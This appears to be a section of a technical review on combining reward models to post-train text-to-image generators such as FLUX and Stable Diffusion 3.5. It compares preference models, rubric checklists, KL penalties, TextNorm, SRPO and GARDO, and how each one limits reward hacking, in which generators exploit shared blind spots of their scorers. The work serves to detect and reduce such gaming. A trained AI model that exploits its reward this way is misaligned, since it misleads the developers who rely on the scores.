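*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* follows much of the test procedure with a far stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev. The researchers saved the generator at five stages of training and had two language models compare its pictures with those of the original model on 1,000 prompts. The Gemini judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second picture. When the researchers trained the generator on a preference model alone, that model's score kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then declined.

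The table gives the share of comparisons won against the original generator, with each figure taken from the best of the five stages. The "new preference model" was trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where people compare pictures from different generators. The yes-or-no checklists are like Ban and colleagues', but they also include a check for anything in the picture that the prompt did not request.

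| Training reward | Gemini as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| New preference model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with extra stages for composition and text | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| PickScore and checklists | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| New preference model and checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |

The ensemble of three CLIP-based scorers did much worse than PickScore alone, according to both judges. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the ensemble run followed an older recipe in which two of the five training stages added rewards for composition and legible text. The checklists, which cover specific contents instead of general appeal, improved on both preference models.

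The two judges disagree about which preference model is better on its own. Gemini favours the new model by 4.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 favours PickScore by 10 points. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, so Gemini is a less independent judge of the last two rows. A developer with only one automated judge would not have noticed the disagreement or Gemini's reduced independence.

In live human votes on Arena, the generator's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses against other generators, rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after training with the mixed reward. That difference corresponds to winning about 58% of direct comparisons with the original. The voters came from the same website as the new preference model's training data, so the result is weaker evidence about people with other tastes.

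The best generator trained with this mixed reward still produced the 205 failures described at the start, with their garbled text and drift towards photorealism. The checklist for unrequested content applied only to the 31% of training prompts that a language model had classified as strict, so it did not penalise unrequested text on the rest.

The researchers then trained another generator with detectors for both flaws. Its win rate was almost unchanged, at 63.5%. The first generator had clearly lost on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the second lost on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Fixing the flaws found in one round therefore does not remove the need for another inspection.

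### KL penalties and a second reward

In the language-model experiments, a KL penalty helped limit reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that with image generators the penalty mainly slows it. Runs with the penalty took longer to reach a given reward, but their pictures at that reward showed much the same flaws as those from runs without the penalty.

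A standard formula helps to explain this. If R(x) is the reward for picture x and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a generator that produces x with probability

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

Suppose a flawed picture starts out 1,000 times less likely than a sound one but scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the higher score multiplies its relative likelihood by 7.4, so it remains 135 times less likely. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, and the flawed picture becomes 22 times more likely than the sound one. A stronger penalty keeps the flawed picture rare, but it equally holds back a real improvement that starts out just as unlikely and scores the same 2 points higher, because the penalty depends on how unusual a picture is and not on whether it deserves its score.

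A second reward can supply some of that information. Liang and colleagues trained a generator with GenEval's automatic checks as the reward. It learned to produce the requested objects but simplified the rest of the scene, often leaving the background empty. When HPSv2 was added as a second reward, the generator still produced the objects, and the scenes became richer again. The two rewards complement each other here because GenEval does not penalise empty backgrounds, which tend to make a picture less attractive.

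The evidence for this is example pictures, not counts or human ratings. Adding a reward may also work partly by slowing progress on the first one, as the KL penalty does. In a related experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 300 rounds of training on GenEval alone brought the GenEval score to 0.976, while training on GenEval, HPSv2 and CLIP together brought it to 0.924. To separate the two effects, a developer should compare pictures from both runs at the same GenEval score, as Liang and colleagues matched the reward in their KL comparison.

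They also report that the second reward only delayed the shortcuts and made them milder. With enough further training, empty or repetitive scenes could still take over, so they recommend stopping early. The developer cannot use the reward score to decide when to stop, because it may still be rising. That decision has to be based on the outside judgements collected at each stage, and the developer has to save the generator often enough to return to the chosen point.

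## Choosing members and safeguards that fail differently

A developer adding a second reward model has to weigh its accuracy against how far its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose the first model has an error variance of 1. Candidate A is equally accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's. Candidate B is noisier, with an error variance of 1.5, but its correlation is only 0.2. If the two members have error variances v₁ and v₂, their plain average has an error variance of

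(v₁ + v₂ + 2ρ√(v₁v₂)) / 4

The table also gives the share of picture pairs each scorer would order correctly, assuming normal distributions and a quality variance of 1.

| | Candidate alone: error variance | Candidate alone: pairs right | Average with first model: error variance | Average with first model: pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correlation 0.8) | 1.00 | 75.0% | 0.90 | 75.8% |
| B (correlation 0.2) | 1.50 | 71.8% | 0.75 | 77.3% |

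B is the better addition, even though A is more accurate. A becomes the better addition if B's error variance exceeds about 2.0, or if B's variance stays at 1.5 but its correlation with the first model exceeds about 0.45. If B's variance exceeds about 2.4, averaging with B is worse than using the first model alone.

If the weights can be unequal, B can have a higher variance and still be the better choice. With the best possible weights, the limit is a variance of 3.6, where B would get only about a sixth of the weight. But the developer has to estimate those weights from labelled pairs, and in a small test, Afrin and Shihab found no clear gain from doing so.

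### Vision-language models as members

Vision-language models are the most common alternative to CLIP and BLIP. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues pass the picture and prompt through Qwen2-VL, and a small network turns the resulting features into the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score distribution described earlier. The predicted probability that people prefer picture 1 to picture 2 is then

P = ∬ N(r₁; μ₁, σ₁) · N(r₂; μ₂, σ₂) / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) dr₁ dr₂

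If two pictures' mean scores differ by 2 and both standard deviations are zero, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring picture is preferred is 0.88. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to about 0.73. When an annotator chooses the lower-scoring picture, the loss is then 1.3 instead of 2.1, so a label that may be wrong adds less to the total loss.

Ma and colleagues also trained CLIP under the same conditions. On the HPDv3 test set, CLIP was right on 63.5% of pairs and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 76.9%. So on at least 13.4% of the pairs, Qwen was right and CLIP was wrong. But CLIP could also have been wrong on every pair that Qwen got wrong. Changing the type of backbone is not enough by itself to improve accuracy, since a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL was less accurate than CLIP on three of the four test sets.

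HPSv3 also adds fewer new human judgements than its new dataset suggests. According to *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), its training mixture includes part of HPSv2's data and samples of PickScore's and ImageReward's. HPSv3 could therefore have learned any preferences those annotators shared, despite its different backbone and much better judgement of position than the older models.

UnifiedReward builds on a different vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found it less accurate than HPSv3 on HPDv3 (72.0% against 76.0%) but slightly more accurate on GenAI-Bench (72.4% against 71.0%). A version that writes out its reasoning before scoring was less accurate on all four of the paper's test sets. On Hong and colleagues' pairs with structural flaws, UnifiedReward did no better than ImageReward, so a newer backbone doesn't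 necessarily remove that blind spot.

*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLaVA-Reward, which addresses a weakness in how multimodal language models process pictures. The picture comes before the prompt, so its features cannot take in information from the words, and visual detail fades in the deeper layers. LLaVA-Reward adds a cross-attention step that combines the network's final state with picture features from before the language model, and a linear layer turns the result into a score. The version that judges prompt match most accurately only compares two pictures, so an ensemble needs the Bradley-Terry version, which scores each picture separately.

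LLaVA-Reward was trained on ImageReward's preference data plus 70,000 constructed pairs for prompt match. On MJ-Bench, excluding ties, it was right on 91.2% of pairs that tested for artefacts, compared with 81.8% for ImageReward. On prompt match, LLaVA-Reward scored 66.2% and ImageReward 64.7%. HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2 that still uses CLIP, beat both models on both tests, scoring 93.5% on artefacts and 70.1% on prompt match. LLaVA-Reward's advantage is much larger when ties are included, apparently because they count as errors.

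These accuracies don't measure how often models make the same mistakes, but Ma and colleagues found some visual evidence that vision-language models and CLIP-based models fail differently. They repeatedly generated a batch of pictures, kept the highest-scoring one, added noise to it and generated again from there. Selection with PickScore led to over-saturated colours and pictures that did not fit the prompt, while selection with HPSv3 gave more coherent pictures. In a comparison of 100 pictures, people preferred HPSv3's selections to ImageReward's 87% of the time. However, a few rounds of selection put only mild pressure on a reward model, and HPSv3 also turned out to have a colour problem.

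### Rewards built on a generator's features

Generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 learn to remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. To do this, the network must represent details that captions rarely mention, so a reward model built on that network might have different blind spots from CLIP's.

DiNa-LRM, by Liu and colleagues, adds noise to the latent and passes it with the prompt through the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network combines features from three of those layers into a score. The noise level t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Training uses all levels but treats comparisons at high noise as less certain:

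P(A over B) = Φ( (s_A − s_B) / √(2(2t² + 0.01)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score difference of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 at t = 0.4, the level normally used for scoring, and 0.62 at t = 0.8. Scoring the same pair again can give a different result because the noise is random, but at t = 0.4 only 2.3% of repeated decisions differed from the usual one. Combining features from three noise levels raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 72.5%.

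DiT-Reward uses the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and almost no noise (t = 0.005). Yang and colleagues average the image features over all positions at each of four layers, join the four averages and convert them into a score with a small network. They trained DiT-Reward with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data mixture as HPSv3. The table compares these models with HPSv2, which showed a colour problem in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

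| Reward model | Backbone | Accuracy on HPDv3 | Flaws after long optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.3% | Vivid backgrounds, unrealistically strong colours |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 76.9% | High saturation and contrast, implausible shapes |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 75.0% | Unrequested people, drift towards anime |
| DiT-Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.6% | Muted colours, unrequested faces, weaker prompt match |

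Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large once with HPSv3 and once with DiT-Reward. GPT-5 rated the pictures from 1 to 10 at 18 stages of training. The ratings averaged 7.18 with HPSv3 and 7.41 with DiT-Reward, compared with 7.29 for the original generator, so by this measure training on HPSv3 lowered average quality. Gemini also rated the DiT-Reward pictures higher than the HPSv3 pictures (7.02 against 6.61), but it rated both above the original generator's (6.53). The HPSv3 pictures matched their prompts slightly better.

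Reward hacking became visible at a similar stage in the HPSv3 and DiT-Reward runs. In both, faces and objects turned frontal and rigid, and invented details accumulated. But the colours grew stronger with HPSv3 and could become muted with DiT-Reward. This is the best available evidence that a new backbone changes a reward model's errors when the human judgements stay the same, although the training losses also differed. Averaging the two rewards might offset the colour errors, but it would still reward rigid, frontal subjects. This evidence is limited to example pictures from one run per reward, and neither run used a CLIP-based model.

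DiNa-LRM and DiT-Reward would probably make a poor pair. Both use Stable Diffusion 3.5 and were trained on HPDv3, and both led generators to add unrequested people or faces. DiT-Reward also relies partly on CLIP, since two of its three text encoders are CLIP models. Liu and colleagues found that DiNa-LRM tends to favor appearance over prompt match, and they recommend combining it with a measure of prompt match.

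A developer who trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 with either model faces a further risk, because the generator and the reward model come from the same network. If that network represents some flaw poorly, the reward model may miss it too. Yang and colleagues see the common origin as an advantage, and it does save time. DiT-Reward takes 54 milliseconds to score a latent directly, compared with 89 for HPSv3. DiT-Reward takes 154 milliseconds to score a finished picture, which a generator with a different latent format would have to supply.

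### TextNorm: comparing the prompt with alternatives

Developers can also keep their members and change how they use the scores. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, propose TextNorm, which scores each picture against its own prompt c₀ and against similar prompts with different meanings, usually written by a language model:

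TextNorm score = exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) / [ exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(r(x, cᵢ)/τ) ]

Here x is the picture, c₁, c₂ and so on are the alternative prompts, and τ controls how strongly score differences count. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs", the alternatives are "three dogs" and "three cats", and τ is 0.1.

| Picture | "Two dogs" | "Three dogs" | "Three cats" | TextNorm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain picture of two dogs | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
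| Vivid picture of three dogs | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

The vivid picture has the higher ordinary score but the lower normalised score. Adding the same amount to all of a picture's scores doesn't change its normalised score, so if every member overrates vivid pictures equally for every prompt, TextNorm removes this shared error without detecting it. It also removes real differences in general appeal, so a picture of two dogs doesn't score higher for being sharper.

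Mistakes about content remain. In one example from Kim, Jeong and colleagues, for the prompt "a book and a teddy bear", CLIP, BLIP-2 (a successor to BLIP), ImageReward and PickScore all scored a picture that annotators had labelled bad above one they had labelled good. For "an apple and a deer", the two CLIP-based models ranked the pictures correctly, but the two BLIP-based models did not. Kim, Jeong and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is.

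On its own benchmark of 27,500 pictures, TextNorm combined normalised scores from ImageReward and PickScore, either as a mean or with a penalty for disagreement. For prompts that specify a number of objects, the chance that a good picture outscored a bad one was 0.807, compared with 0.731 for PickScore and 0.657 for ImageReward. Much of the gain may come from combining two models. Averaged over all prompts, normalising PickScore alone raised this chance only from 0.764 to 0.780, while adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. The effects of normalising and combining are hard to separate without a test of the two models combined but not normalised. The choice of alternative prompts for normalising also matters, since using random ones lowered the figure to 0.641.

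With supervised fine-tuning, human judges preferred the TextNorm generator for prompt match about twice as often as the comparison generators, and picture quality was similar. Reinforcement learning improved prompt match even more but lowered picture quality. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they tuned TextNorm on labels from annotators who focused on prompt match. TextNorm also removes general appeal from the score, which could explain the drop too.

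### SRPO: subtracting a second wording

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use a similar cancellation in SRPO, which needs only one reward model. They add a desired description to the prompt, such as "Realistic photo", and then an undesired one, such as "CG Render". The reward is the difference between the two scores. For a CLIP-based model, this is

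r = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

where f(x) is the picture vector and C₁ and C₂ are the text vectors for the two wordings. Anything in the picture that raises both scores equally cancels.

Shen and colleagues train the generator with a procedure they call Direct-Align. They add known noise to a picture, have the generator remove a small part of it, and subtract the rest exactly. This gives a clear picture to score even when the noise was heavy. They then update the generator along the gradient of the reward. They also tested Direct-Align with the ordinary HPSv2.1 score.

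The table compares five ways of training FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1. The first four raise HPSv2.1's ordinary score, and SRPO raises the difference. The last two columns give the share of pictures that annotators rated excellent.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
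| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

All three reward models scored the first four trained generators above the original, but the share of pictures rated excellent overall fell slightly each time. SRPO raised that share more than fivefold, yet HPSv2.1 scores did not reflect the improvement and ImageReward scores barely did. The sum of the three scores is higher for Direct-Align than for SRPO. These results are close to direct evidence of a blind spot shared by CLIP- and BLIP-based models, but they are averages over many prompts and cannot show how often the models misjudge the same pair of images.

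Shen and colleagues argue that combining reward models only trades one bias against another. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas, and that these models also tend to prefer smooth pictures with little detail. Averaging would dilute the three colour preferences, since each belongs to one member, but not the shared preference for smoothness. These patterns may not hold for every generator. Yuan and colleagues found less vivid colour after training with PickScore than with HPSv2, while Ma and colleagues found over-saturation with PickScore.

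SRPO subtracts an image's score under one wording from its score under another, so it can remove a shared error only if the error affects both scores equally. If a model associates over-smooth skin with "Realistic photo", the subtraction preserves that error. The developer also has to choose words that the reward model handles well. "Cyberpunk", which is rare in HPSv2's training data, produced grid-like artefacts.

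### GARDO: restraining doubtful pictures

In GARDO, He and colleagues train on one reward and use two other reward models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, to find suspicious pictures. The method has four parts:

1. For each picture, calculate the share of other pictures in the batch that it beats on the training reward. Subtract the average of the same share for the two other models. The result is the picture's uncertainty.
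2. Apply the KL penalty only to the most uncertain pictures, initially the top 10%.
3. Update the reference generator for the penalty to the current generator at least every 100 training steps, so that the penalty does not hold back further progress.
4. Give good pictures more weight if they differ from the others for the same prompt.

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two reward models has an uncertainty of 0.70, so it will probably get the penalty. If it beats 95%, 90% and 96%, its uncertainty is only 0.02. GARDO therefore cannot detect an error on which all three models agree. Resetting the reference makes this weakness worse, because the generator can drift far from its starting point in small steps that go undetected.

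The method worked well when He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's automatic checks, a reward very different from the other two.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
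| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO kept the full GenEval gain and avoided most of the loss in the other scores. The ordinary penalty preserved PickScore and HPSv3 better but slowed progress on GenEval.

He and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, still using ImageReward and the LAION predictor to find suspicious images. This is a harder case because in the SRPO experiments, ImageReward scores rose along with HPSv2.1 scores while human ratings fell. He and colleagues report higher scores from other reward models and show better-looking examples, but they give no human ratings, so it is unclear whether GARDO would have caught that failure.

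### Putting scores on a common scale

A member whose scores vary widely can dominate a plain sum. In the SRPO experiments, ReFL raised PickScore by 0.30 and HPSv2.1 by 0.009, so PickScore's change would count about 34 times as much in the sum. The gap between their average scores (about 23 and 0.29) does not affect this weighting.

One remedy is to divide each member's scores by their typical standard deviation among pictures for the same prompt. The developer should measure this once, on the original generator's pictures, and keep it fixed, because recalculating it for every prompt can turn tiny differences between near-identical pictures into large ones. He et al. found that removing such a per-prompt division from their training algorithm slightly reduced reward hacking. Ranks and win rates also give members a common scale and limit the effect of one extreme score, but they discard how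 far apart two pictures' scores are.

Members whose scores have equal spread can still differ in how informative they are, since one member's spread may be mostly error. With labelled pairs, a developer can instead fit a multiplier for each member so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the multiplied scores, best predicts the human choices. A member whose scores predict those choices poorly gets a small multiplier.

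### A procedure for choosing

1. Have several people judge pairs of pictures from the generator that the ensemble will score, and start with the most accurate single model.
2. Look for candidates that differ from it in both backbone and preference data. Pairing HPSv3 with another Qwen-based model changes neither the backbone family nor, in some cases, the data.
3. Put all scores on a common scale. Add the candidate that most reduces the error variance of the average, and stop when the reduction no longer justifies the cost.
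4. If every member misses the same flaw, add a signal for it, such as ArtifactReward for malformed objects, or retrain a member with Su and colleagues' CrossPairs for composition.
5. Choose a safeguard to suit the remaining error. TextNorm and SRPO can cancel a bias that does not depend on the prompt, while GARDO needs at least one auxiliary model without the error.
6. Optimise a generator against the ensemble and have people review its pictures throughout. Choose high-scoring pictures at random, including those on which the members agree. A sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing a flaw that affects one such picture in 20.
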